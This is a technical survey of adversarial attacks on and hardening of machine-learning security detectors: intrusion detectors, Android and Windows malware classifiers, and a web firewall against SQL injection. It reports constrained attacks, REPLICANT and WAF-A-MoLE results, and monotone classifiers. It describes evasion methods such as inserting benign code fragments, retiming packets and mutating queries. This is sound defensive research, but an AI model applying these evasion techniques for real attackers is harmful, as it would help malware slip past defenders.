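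The attack can also repair a vector after each step. If a rule defines one feature by an expression, the repair overwrites that feature with the calculated value. In the second version of the flow, this would return the mean to 600. The simulated attack can therefore change the mean only by changing the total or the number of packets, as a real attacker would have to.

This repair works only for equalities with a single feature on one side, so inequalities still depend on the penalty. It makes a noticeable difference where it applies. In a credit-scoring test, the two gradient attacks satisfied all five equality rules every time, while a search-based attack satisfied one of the rules in only 32% of its examples and another in only 8%.

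### Rejecting inputs that break a rule

A defender can also check inputs against the rules while the detector is in use. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a monitoring system that quarantines any input that violates a constraint. This would stop someone who can alter the numbers directly, for example by tampering with flow records on their way to the classifier. It would also help with self-reported data, such as loan applications.

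If an attacker edits real traffic instead, the features stay consistent because the intrusion detector calculates them from the packets it captures. If the attacker pads the flow to 9,000 bytes in 10 packets, the detector calculates a mean of 900, and every rule holds. In the notation used earlier, the vector φ(z) of any real flow z satisfies every correct constraint. A rejection filter can therefore stop such a flow only if one of its rules is wrong, and that rule will also reject harmless traffic that breaks it. For example, the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet does not hold on local networks that allow larger packets.

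Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, describe an attack that illustrates the problem. Many detectors for industrial networks divide traffic into time windows and calculate features for each window. The attack slightly shifts when packets are sent, without changing their contents or order, so that some fall into a neighbouring window. If each of the ten packets in the example had 600 bytes and two moved to the next window, the first window would have 8 packets and 4,800 bytes and the second would have 2 packets and 1,200 bytes. The features within each window would still be consistent with one another. Ennaji and colleagues report that the attack reduced detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute and made little difference to others.

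Some detectors look for vectors that are unlikely rather than impossible. MANDA, for example, learns the usual shape of the data and flags an input if the classifier's label does not fit that shape. This covers more than a list of rules can, but an attacker can also imitate ordinary data. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) changed flow features with a generative model trained to produce realistic data. It found that MANDA and another detector recognised the results less well than the output of standard attacks. Because the method changes flow features rather than packets, it does not by itself produce traffic that an attacker could send.

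### How the Constrained Adaptive Attack works

A defender testing whether a classifier is robust needs an attack that is good at finding valid vectors. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines a fast method with a slow one for this purpose. The attack is white-box and can move an example by at most 0.5 in straight-line distance.

The fast method follows the gradient of the objective above, including its penalties. After each step, it brings the vector back within the distance limit and repairs it. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, for example if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps improved the objective. It runs once from the original example and once from a random point nearby, because a single search can get stuck among invalid vectors.

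If the gradient method fails on an example, the attack tries a genetic search, which produces 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations and keeps those that do best at fooling the classifier, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. The search needs only the classifier's scores, so it can handle rules with no useful gradient.

The researchers tested the attack on five neural networks designed for tabular data. The table shows the accuracy of three of them (TabTransformer, RLN and VIME) on the malicious examples before and after each attack.

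| Task and network | No attack | Gradient only | Search only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| Phishing, VIME | 92.5% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% |

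For phishing, the gradient method accounted for most of the attack's effect, and running it before the search cut the time to attack TabTransformer from 75 seconds to 17. For botnets it had no effect, probably because 360 rules leave few valid vectors in the gradient's direction. The search showed that VIME was not robust, and it took a fourth network, TabNet, from 96.1% to zero. A defender who had tested the botnet detectors with only the gradient method would have concluded that all of them were robust.

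RLN's 94.0% is also misleading. A high score against a limited search may only mean that the search stopped too early. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of generations, the accuracy of RLN and VIME on botnets fell below 40%, and with 1,000 generations it fell to zero. TabTransformer and the fifth network, STG, remained robust.

### How ignoring the rules distorts a test

TabularBench, the benchmark in Simonetto and colleagues' other 2024 paper, applies the combined attack to more than 200 models. Three of its five datasets cover security tasks: the botnet and phishing data, and the Windows malware data that Dyrmishi and colleagues prepared. The other two cover credit scoring and survival in intensive care.

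The benchmark compares attacks that follow the rules of valid data with attacks that ignore them. Testing with attacks that ignore the rules made two detectors look much safer than they were. The VIME botnet detector scored 95.1% against an attack that ignored the rules, the same as with no attack, but 40.8% against one that followed them. The RLN phishing detector scored 90.1% when the attack ignored the rules and 10.8% when it followed them.

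Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ran seven standard attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a long-established intrusion detection dataset. They then discarded invalid results, such as a flow with two protocols at once or a TCP connection to a service that does not use TCP. Up to 80.3% of an attack's results were invalid. Discarding them reduced the measured severity of most attacks by between 52% and almost 100%, so the researchers concluded that earlier studies had greatly overstated how vulnerable intrusion detectors are.

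The two studies count invalid vectors differently. Suppose an attack that ignores the rules evades a detector with 80 of 100 malicious flows, but 70 of those 80 are invalid. If the tester counts all 80 as successes, the detector's robust accuracy is 20%. If the tester counts the invalid ones as failed attacks, as TabularBench does, robust accuracy is 90%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the attack did not search for valid vectors. An attack that did might succeed with 50 flows, for a robust accuracy of 50%.

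Grini and colleagues' filtered results have this weakness. For one type of network, four of the seven attacks produced no valid examples, and the researchers suggest that complex models resist constrained attacks better. But an attack that ignores the rules also never got past the VIME botnet detector, while a search that respected them did so more than half the time. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which network constraints did not significantly improve robustness.

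The filter may also have been too lenient. The published procedure checks protocols, services, flags and yes-or-no features, but not relations between continuous quantities. So it would not reject the impossible flow in the example, which has 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 900. Grini and colleagues used the filter to evaluate attacks and did not test it as a defence. They changed only feature vectors and produced no working traffic.

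### Training without the rules

A 2023 study by Simonetto and colleagues found that the rules of valid data matter less in training than in testing. They trained each network on PGD perturbations that ignored the rules, then attacked it with methods that followed them. They concluded that training on unconstrained examples, which take less computation to produce, "is sufficient".

The table shows accuracy on malicious examples against the genetic search, first with its usual settings and then with four times as many candidates.

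| Task and network | Ordinary training, usual search | Adversarial training, usual search | Ordinary training, larger search | Adversarial training, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnet, RLN | 94.0% | 97.1% | 1.0% | 96.8% |
| Botnet, VIME | 40.8% | 94.0% | 1.3% | 90.7% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 18.2% | 56.8% | 5.6% | 41.5% |
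| Phishing, RLN | 23.6% | 56.3% | 13.4% | 40.3% |
| Phishing, VIME | 56.5% | 70.0% | 29.3% | 58.9% |

For botnets, the conclusion holds up well. The larger search reduced the ordinary RLN detector to 1.0% but the adversarially trained one only to 96.8%. This agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet experiment, in which unrealistic training examples protected the detector as well as realistic ones did. For phishing, "sufficient" is too strong. Training on unconstrained examples helped every network, but the larger search still got well over a third of phishing addresses past each one.

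Like PAD's, this training can work because a detector that resists a wide enough set of perturbations also resists the valid ones among them. The 2023 study compared training on unconstrained examples with ordinary training, but not with training on examples that satisfy the rules, so it can't show whether the rules would have improved the phishing results.

The robust accuracy figures also leave out false positives, because the researchers attacked only malicious examples. The phishing data contains equal numbers of phishing and legitimate addresses, so readers can calculate the false positive rate from TabularBench's accuracy and detection rates.

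| Phishing detector | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | False positives, ordinary training | False positives, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 6% | 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 6% | 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 7% | 8% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 5% | 59% |

The two detectors with the best robust accuracy after adversarial training also had by far the most false alarms. TabNet flagged 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack, but it also flagged 59% of legitimate ones. The other three detectors reached 56% to 70% under attack, but their false positive rates rose by only about one to three percentage points. On the botnet data, VIME improved from 40.8% to 94.0% with no loss of precision, the share of alarms that are correct. TabNet detected only 0.2% of botnet traffic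 after adversarial training, even with no attack.

TabularBench also tested whether synthetic data makes adversarial training more effective. In 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, at least one kind of synthetic data improved robustness to attacks that respect the rules. Cutmix, the simplest method, most often did best. It makes a new row by mixing half the features of two examples with the same label. This does not ensure that a flow's packets, total and mean stay consistent, which is further evidence that training data can be useful without obeying every rule. But some of the other synthetic data made detectors unusable. One VIME botnet model had a robust accuracy of 100% because it labelled practically all traffic as malicious. Simonetto and colleagues left such models out of their main comparisons.

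On this evidence, a defender of a network detector should first use the rules in testing. Training without them is a reasonable starting point, as long as the defender then runs a long search for valid evasions and checks the false positive rate.

### What a valid vector leaves unproved

A vector can satisfy every rule on the list and still describe traffic that can't exist. Suppose a flow record has 10 packets, 9,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 900 bytes, with a smallest packet of 850 bytes and a largest of 860. The mean equals total bytes divided by packets, the smallest packet is no larger than the largest, and no packet exceeds 1,500 bytes. But ten packets of 850 to 860 bytes can't average 900. The defender would have to add a rule that the mean lies between the smallest and largest packet sizes, and there is no general way to know when a list of rules is complete.

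Even if suitable packets exist, the attacker may be unable to send them. A flow usually includes replies, and the attacker does not control how many bytes the other computer returns. The edited traffic must also still carry out the attack. A receiving program may reject a padded command, and an attack that works by overwhelming a server may fail if the traffic is sent more slowly. The botnet rule against reducing the number of connections is a rough way to preserve the attack, but a bot could keep all its connections and still fail to deliver any instructions.

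To check this, a tester has to edit the packets, send them to a test machine, confirm that the attack succeeds and extract the features again. The attack by Ennaji and colleagues changes packet timing, which an attacker controls, instead of feature values. But they evaluated it on two industrial datasets, which does not show whether the retimed attack would still succeed against working equipment.

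The distance limit can be as misleading as a missing rule. Simonetto and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that a human operator might notice large changes. Grini and colleagues reply that imperceptibility is irrelevant because nobody looks at network data the way people look at images. The choice of limit can decide the result. When Simonetto and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 5 for phishing addresses, the accuracy of an adversarially trained TabNet fell to zero, but it stayed above 40% when synthetic data was added.

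The malware results in TabularBench probably depend on this limit too. All five networks kept an accuracy of 93% or more without any special training, and Simonetto and colleagues call them "completely robust". Yet AIMED, which edits program files, had reduced the accuracy of Dyrmishi and colleagues' random forest, which used the same features, to 76.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the classifiers differ, but AIMED also changed its examples far more than the feature-space attacks in that study did. The benchmark's scores apply to small changes that obey seven rules, and an attacker who edits the file has no reason to keep the changes small.

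## Training on perturbations that yield working inputs

A defender can start from a capability set, which is a list of edits that leave an input working, instead of from the rules of valid data. The defender then trains only on the vectors those edits produce. These vectors include side-effect features automatically, but the defender has to choose the edits in advance.

### The training loop and its costs

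Tong and colleagues used the basic retraining loop with PDFs generated by EvadeML. They repeatedly edited detected malware and extracted its features again until the detector missed it. They then added the evasive versions to the training data, retrained the detector and attacked it again. Ten rounds took about six days with only 40 malicious files.

Retraining usually takes less time than building the modified objects and, if the features describe behaviour, running them. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) estimated that full training would take seven years on their equipment for a detector that reads reports of what Windows programs do in a sandbox. Their search makes 50,000 to 200,000 edits in each of 15 rounds, and every edited program would have to run for 150 seconds. Training took about 45 hours when they edited the reports instead of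 the programs.

Android researchers use a similar shortcut. They record once which features each code fragment adds, then apply that record to feature vectors instead of rebuilding the app. In the five-feature example, applying the record for the maps code would switch on both the maps call and the location permission, so the search could not add one without the other. This is nearly as fast as an ordinary feature-space attack. The resulting vector corresponds to a real app as long as the record is complete and the inserted fragments don't interfere with each other.

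Large searches would be impractical without the shortcut. REPLICANT, the attack in the paper of the same name, trains for up to 2.5 million steps in its standard settings. If rewriting took ten seconds per step, 2.5 million steps would take more than nine months, and hardening one detector requires repeating the training 15 times.

### How REPLICANT chooses code fragments

The paper separates the set of available edits, called the capability set, from the strategy for choosing among them. The edits are code fragments that earlier researchers took from harmless apps, the same kind Pierazzi and colleagues used. Of these fragments, 3,143 change at least one of the study's 10,000 Drebin features.

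Earlier Android attacks mostly start from scratch with every app. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to learn a reusable policy. The policy is a neural network that takes the app's current feature vector and assigns a probability to each fragment. REPLICANT first rules out fragments that would add no new features, conflict with code already inserted, or add too many permissions or classes.

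In the black-box version, the policy also decides when to submit the app to the detector. The attacker trains the policy against a substitute detector, with a reward of 100 for evasion and a penalty of 1 for every fragment added and every submission that the detector flags. If the app evades detection on its third submission, after the policy has added six fragments, the total reward is 100 − 6 − 2 = 92. The policy therefore learns to use few fragments and few submissions.

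The researchers tested the policy on 1,764 pairs of substitute and target detectors, which could differ in classifier, features and training year. It evaded the target within 20 queries 78.8% of the time. When they instead submitted apps that had evaded the substitute, without changing them further, only 43.3% evaded the target. The policy transferred to new detectors much better than the modified apps did, which suggests that a fixed collection of evasive apps does not represent an active attacker well.

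The hardening experiments used a white-box version because a defender has full access to the detector. This version checks the detector's confidence after every fragment, and its reward is five times the reduction. For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 earns a reward of 1.

Hardening takes 15 rounds, following the scheme that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had used for Windows. Each round trains a policy from scratch against the current detector and saves every distinct evasive vector found during training. The saved vectors include those from the half-trained policy, which are more varied than those from a fully trained one.

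Evasive vectors become harder to find as the detector improves. In one test, the search found 16,209 in the first round and 1,717 in the fifth. With the same amount of practice in every round, it found only 82 in the fifteenth. Doubling the practice every five rounds raised the yield to 3,444 in round 11, but it fell to 221 by round 15. A defender who kept the practice constant could easily have attributed the low yield to a robust detector rather than to too little practice.

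### Hardening with a learned policy and with a greedy attack

The researchers compared this training with the same loop using APG, the white-box attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. APG ranks the fragments by how much each contributes to a benign classification and adds the highest-ranked ones first. Both attacks used the same fragments, so any difference in results came from their strategies.

The apps came from Google Play between 2021 and 2024, and about 10% were malware. All seven detectors used Drebin's features. SecSVM is the version of Drebin that spreads its weights evenly. DeepDrebin, RAMDA, HCC and DRMD are neural networks trained in different ways. RAMDA here is a classifier, not the feature set of the same name. The table shows attack success rates after 15 rounds, averaged over repeated runs.

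| Detector | REPLICANT attack, trained on REPLICANT | REPLICANT attack, trained on APG | APG attack, trained on REPLICANT | APG attack, trained on APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
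| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| **Mean** | **9.9%** | **62.4%** | **16.3%** | **35.6%** |

After detectors were trained with REPLICANT, the REPLICANT and APG attacks each succeeded less than 17% of the time on average. REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time on average against detectors trained with APG, compared with 9.9% against those trained with REPLICANT. HCC was a clear exception to the benefit of REPLICANT training, as APG still got 51.2% of malware past it. APG succeeded slightly less often against HCC and DeepDrebin when they were trained with APG instead of REPLICANT.

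The linear SVM is the most puzzling case, because fifteen rounds of training on APG did nothing to protect it, even from APG. The researchers attribute APG's weakness as a training attack to its fixed, greedy search, which concentrates on a small share of the fragments.

For example, suppose some malware scores 2.5, the threshold is 1.5, and five fragments lower the score by 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. A greedy search always picks the first two, which bring the score down to 1.2. If retraining stops those two from lowering the score, the other three still bring it down to 1.1. The greedy search would find them in the next round, but it would need many rounds to work through 3,143 fragments. A search that tries many combinations would probably have used all five fragments in the first round.

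The evasion tests also leave out most of the malware, because they used only apps that every detector caught before the attack. Across the study's three feature sets, detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022 and 86.6% from 2023, even without an attack. The 9.9% figure therefore describes only the minority of malware that was easiest to recognise. The researchers also applied the fragments' recorded effects to vectors instead of building and running the final apps. Because the fragments only add content, the tests don't cover an attacker who hides API calls, as Scano and colleagues did.

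### The cost on ordinary apps

In the first month after training, the detectors' average F1 was 80.4% without hardening, 77.3% after training with APG and 74.8% after training with REPLICANT. The loss varied a great deal between classifiers:

| Detector | F1, not hardened | F1, trained on REPLICANT | F1, trained on APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7% | 73.7% | 80.7% |
| SecSVM | 78.7% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
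| Random forest | 83.3% | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| RAMDA | 80.9% | 79.6% | 77.5% |
| HCC | 82.3% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| DRMD | 76.8% | 65.9% | 71.3% |

The random forest seems to offer the best trade-off, with attack success rates below 4% and a loss of 1.5 points of F1. SecSVM lost almost 18 points of F1.

Bostani and colleagues found that training on working apps barely changed the F1 of any classifier, including linear ones. The linear SVM lost eight points here, so training on realistic examples can hurt performance. REPLICANT supplies far more varied examples than a greedy attack, and a linear detector can no longer use any of the harmless-looking features in them as evidence that an app is benign.

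Over three years, the order reversed, and the hardened detectors had a higher average F1 (29.5%) than the unhardened ones (26.7%). Training on modified apps may have prepared them for some of the natural changes in malware. Both figures are too low for practical use, so a detector of this kind needs regular updates even when no one is attacking it.

### When the attacker finds new fragments

A defender can't know every edit that an attacker will use. To simulate this, the researchers hardened the detectors with half of the fragments. They first tested the detectors against attackers who had the same half, then gave the attackers another tenth of the full set at a time until the attackers had every fragment.

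When training and attack used the same fragments, REPLICANT's success rate was 8.7% after training with REPLICANT and 49.5% after training with APG. When the attack used the full set of fragments, the rates were 91.3% and 96.1%, respectively. Training with REPLICANT, the stronger search, remained better at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about five, and neither method gave useful protection against the full set.

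This is the paper's most important result for anyone who might rely on the 9.9% figure. The extra fragments were more pieces of harmless apps from the same collection as the fragments in the training set, not a new technique, and anyone with access to an app store can gather others. The detectors had apparently learned to discount particular features instead of learning that harmless additions don't make malware harmless.

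The researchers conclude that adversarial training has to continue as attackers gain new edits. This is sensible, but it leaves a gap between the first use of a new fragment and the next round of training. The defender also needs some way to notice the fragment.

### Keeping a hardened detector up to date

Defenders often use active learning to cope with concept drift. Analysts label the new apps that the detector is least certain about, and the defender adds them to the training data. In this study, each detector received 400 of these apps a month.

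The researchers tested how these updates affect a hardened detector and proposed a variant called robust active learning. It runs one round of the REPLICANT attack on the malware collected in each period and adds the evasive versions to the update. The table gives averages over three years.

| Training | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
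| Ordinary, with active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, with active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, with robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning restored much of the lost F1 but raised the success rate of white-box attacks on hardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%. The monthly updates contain no adversarial examples, so a detector that fits them closely can become vulnerable again. Robust active learning avoided almost all of this loss of robustness and kept nearly the same F1 as ordinary active learning.

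The attackers in this test were at an important disadvantage because they kept using policies from the original training period. This probably explains why the white-box attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time against the hardened detectors, when a policy trained afresh against them had succeeded 9.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different periods, but the 0.6% for robust active learning would presumably be higher against an attacker who retrained every month. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual figures.

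### Editing behaviour reports of Windows programs

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a neural network that is part of a commercial antivirus product. The network reads a structured report of the files, registry keys, commands, API calls, services and mutexes (named locks that programs use to coordinate) that appeared while a program ran. To produce these reports, they ran 8,600 harmless programs and 17,600 malicious ones in a sandbox.

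Their capability set allows additions to every part of a report and replacements everywhere except in the list of API calls, where a substitution could break the program. It forbids removals. Each edit has to be consistent. For example, if the search renames a file, it also changes the name in every command that uses the file. A learned policy selects the type of edit, its location and its text. It can also target the entries that an explanation tool identifies as most important to the detector's decision.

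The researchers trained one network to separate malware from harmless programs and another to identify malware families. The table shows attack success rates when the attacker could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits, which are generous limits because an average report has about 1,000 entries.

| Training | Malware detection, 1,000 edits | Malware detection, 2,000 edits | Family identification, 1,000 edits | Family identification, 2,000 edits |
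|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Gradient-based perturbations | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Permitted edits to reports | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.5% |

Gradient-based training hardly helped, because most of its perturbations did not correspond to changes that a program could make. Training on permitted edits almost eliminated evasion, and accuracy on unmodified reports stayed at about 99% throughout. The paper describes the final evasion rate as always zero, but its results include rates of 1.6% and 0.5% for the larger number of edits.

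The researchers' robustness test is worth copying. After each round, the retrained network recognised nearly all the modified reports from that round's policy, but this was weak evidence of robustness because a new policy could find different weaknesses. They therefore trained a fresh attacker at the end and tested it on malware that neither the network nor the attacker had seen.

They also prove that a detector resists a capability set with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it becomes a guarantee only if the learned attacker is the best possible, which normally can't be checked. A better attacker might succeed even when the learned one has a measured success rate of 0%.

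Training also changed which evidence the network used. The ordinary malware detector relied heavily on file names, which an attacker can replace freely. After hardening, registry keys and API calls remained important, and commands gained importance. In the family classifier, API calls became the most important evidence, which makes sense because they are the only category in which the attacker could not replace anything.

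The near-perfect results come from an easier setting than Android. All the malware belonged to three families, which the researchers chose because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection. The attacker could not remove entries or change the source code, so the test did not cover malware rewritten to achieve the same result with different API calls.

The evidence that the edits work is also limited. The researchers built a prototype that intercepts a running program's system calls and makes the same changes, and they checked a handful of executions by hand. They did not produce working versions of the evasive malware in the experiment.

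### Training a web firewall on mutated queries

An SQL injection attack puts database commands into text sent to a website. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) hardened ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall, against these attacks. The firewall uses a public collection of rules, each of which matches a suspicious pattern. Experts assign each rule a severity, and the firewall blocks a request if the total severity of the matching rules exceeds a threshold.

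Floris and colleagues used the 62 rules for SQL injection as features and had a learning algorithm set their weights. To harden the resulting detector, they used WAF-A-MoLE, a program that rewrites a malicious query without changing what it does, for instance by altering its spacing, comments or number formats. It tries random changes and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence.

A query is only a line of text, so this loop can build every modified query and extract its features with the actual rules. WAF-A-MoLE made up to 2,000 attempts on each query. The researchers modified 5,000 malicious queries from each of two datasets, added them to the training data and retrained the detector once.

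The table shows the share of malicious queries detected at a false positive rate of 1%. A simple generator produced the harmless queries in the first dataset, and those in the second are based on real traffic. WAF-A-MoLE optimised the test queries separately against each detector.

| Firewall | Dataset 1, no attack | Dataset 1, attacked | Dataset 2, no attack | Dataset 2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
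| Expert weights, best setting | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Linear SVM | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Linear SVM, hardened | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| SecSVM | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| SecSVM, hardened | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Random forest | 87.0% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| Random forest, hardened | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |

Hardening reduced performance on ordinary queries very little and improved it greatly under attack. The paper's claim of an 85% improvement in robustness is relative. On the first dataset, detection under attack rose from 45.9% with the expert weights to 84.9% with the hardened random forest, a gain of 39 percentage points.

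Some of the improvement comes from the side effects of the attack's changes. WAF-A-MoLE's changes stop more than a third of the rules from matching, leave others unaffected and cause some to start matching. The ordinary linear SVM placed most of its weight on rules that the attack could switch off. The hardened SVM gave more weight to rules that the attack could not avoid triggering or that it triggered by accident. A simulated attack that switched rules on and off independently would not have identified these rules.

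SecSVM's results complicate this conclusion, because SecSVM uses that simpler model of the attack. If an attacker can switch up to λ rules, a linear detector's score can fall by at most λ times its largest weight. Training against the worst case is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest weight. For example, if three matching rules have weights of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the total score is 3.0, and losing the first rule reduces it to 1.0. If each rule has a weight of 1.0, the total is still 3.0, but losing one rule reduces it only to 2.0.

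This penalty needs no simulated attacks. On the second dataset, SecSVM detected 98.3% of attacked queries without training on any mutated ones, and hardening added only 0.1 points. On the first dataset, its detection rate fell to 58.7% with all 62 rules and 76.7% with a smaller selection. A defender could reasonably try the penalty first and run the slower loop if the results under attack are poor.

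Another practical advantage of linear models is that an operator can copy the learned weights straight into the existing firewall. The study's main weakness is that it used WAF-A-MoLE to generate the attacks for both training and testing. The test queries were different but had been altered in the same ways as the training queries, so the results don't show how well the firewall would detect attacks rewritten in ways WAF-A-MoLE doesn't support.

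### Rewritten executables and weaker training attacks

Training is especially slow for networks that read the raw bytes of a program. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, studied whether such networks could learn to resist attacks that rewrite executables without breaking them, including the kind of instruction rewriting described earlier. A summary of the project, CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), gives the main results. (CPS-VO is a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems.)

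Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of programs to the training data without searching for evasive ones, did not stop the best attacks. In most cases, training on a lower-effort version of an attack made the network more robust to the full version. At best, this training reduced one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. This is encouraging for defenders who can't run the full attack thousands of times, although Wang and colleagues had less success with a weakened attack on source code.

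Training on some attacks can also improve robustness to other types of attack. A gradient-guided method designed for fields other than malware helped as well.

The amount of computation remained a problem. Lucas, Lin and colleagues point out in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* that both training and testing need large numbers of adversarial examples. Their later work examines Greedy-training, a faster method that does not need them.

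### Separating the edits from the search

Every result in this section depends on which edits the attacker could make and how well the attack searched them. *REPLICANT* separates these two factors in a small experiment on undefended detectors. The experiment used either the full set of fragments or a reduced set of 662 edits, and compared REPLICANT with AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that organises the edits into a tree.

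| Search | 662 edits | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| REPLICANT | 76.6% | 95.5% |

The same detectors looked either fairly resistant or almost defenceless, depending on the combination of edits and search method. More edits helped the stronger search but hindered the weaker one, which had more options than it could explore. A defender who added new edits to a weak training attack might therefore make the training worse. In the main experiments, when the substitute resembled the target, choosing fragments at random succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the learned policy. This shows that much of an attack's success can come from the edits alone.

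Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that defenders should train on all the edits an attacker can make, and only on those. In their experiment, training on gradient-based perturbations, most of which no program could produce, gave almost no protection. But including every possible edit is difficult, as REPLICANT's 91.3% success rate with the full set of fragments shows.

Defenders can estimate how well their detector resists edits it wasn't trained on by withholding some edits from training and giving them to the test attacker. If the attacker's success rate jumps, the detector has learned little beyond the edits used in training. If the rate stays low, the defender should repeat the test with a longer search and a newly trained attacker before trusting the result.

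## Classifiers whose score cannot fall when content is added

Training with REPLICANT gave Android detectors little protection against attackers with new code fragments, even though the fragments only added content to an app. A monotone classifier can resist all such additions, including ones the defender has never seen, because its malicious score never falls when a feature's value rises.

This approach relies on two facts: adding content to malware is safer for the attacker than removing content the malware may need, and nobody wants a harmless program to look malicious. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine out of ten studies of evading PDF detectors only added content.

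### Why two kinds of monotonicity are enough

For two feature vectors, x ≤ x′ means that no entry of x′ is lower than the matching entry of x. A classifier f is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′.

Attackers edit objects, not vectors, so the feature mapping φ needs a similar property. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* defines φ as monotone for a set M of modifications if φ(z) ≤ φ(z′) whenever modifications from M can turn object z into z′.

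Suppose both are monotone, the detector flags the malware z, and the attacker turns z into z′. Then:

1. φ(z) ≤ φ(z′), because φ is monotone for M.
2. f(φ(z)) ≤ f(φ(z′)), because f is monotone.
3. f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, because the detector flags z, so f(φ(z′)) ≥ τ and the detector also flags z′.

The proof holds for any number of modifications and any threshold, even if the attacker knows every weight. If M contains every way of adding content, no additive attack can succeed. However, the proof doesn't cover malware that the detector misses from the start.

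A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. The same restriction on every layer makes a neural network monotone, as long as its activation functions never decrease. Decision-tree software can enforce monotonicity by limiting the values on each side of a split.

### What the constraint costs

The five-feature detector from the start of the report has negative weights for the advertising library (−1.0) and the maps call (−1.2). Suppose a calendar call also has a weight of −0.5. The simplest way to make this detector monotone is to set all three weights to zero and leave the threshold at 1.5.

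| App | Ordinary score | Score without negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with SMS and command execution | 3.5, flagged | 3.5, flagged |
| Same malware, with advertising, maps and location added | 1.6, flagged | 3.8, flagged |
| Same malware, with the calendar call added too | 1.1, missed | 3.8, flagged |
| Harmless backup app with all six features | 1.1, passed | 3.8, flagged |
| Harmless messaging app without command execution or calendar | 0.1, passed | 2.3, flagged |

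Padding no longer hides the malware, but both harmless apps now cause false alarms. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would clear the messaging app and still catch the malware. The backup app would still be flagged, because it has every feature of the original malware and must therefore score at least as high. No monotone detector can flag the original malware without also flagging this app.

The accuracy lost to monotonicity therefore depends on how often a harmless program contains all the features the detector extracts from a malicious one. This should happen less often if the detector extracts more kinds of suspicious feature.

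### Histograms, averages and padding

Some features can fall when an attacker adds content. Suppose a program contains 100 characters of readable text, 20 of which are percent signs. If the attacker adds 100 letters, the share of percent signs falls from 20% to 10%. A monotone classifier that treats a high share as suspicious will then give the program a lower score. Averages have the same weakness, since adding small packets to a network flow lowers its mean packet size. A count of percent signs is safe because it stays at 20 when the letters are added.

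The Ember feature set contains histograms of this kind. Gimenez and colleagues compared ordinary and monotone classifiers on Ember and on their 40 hand-picked features, using the same eight black-box attacks for both.

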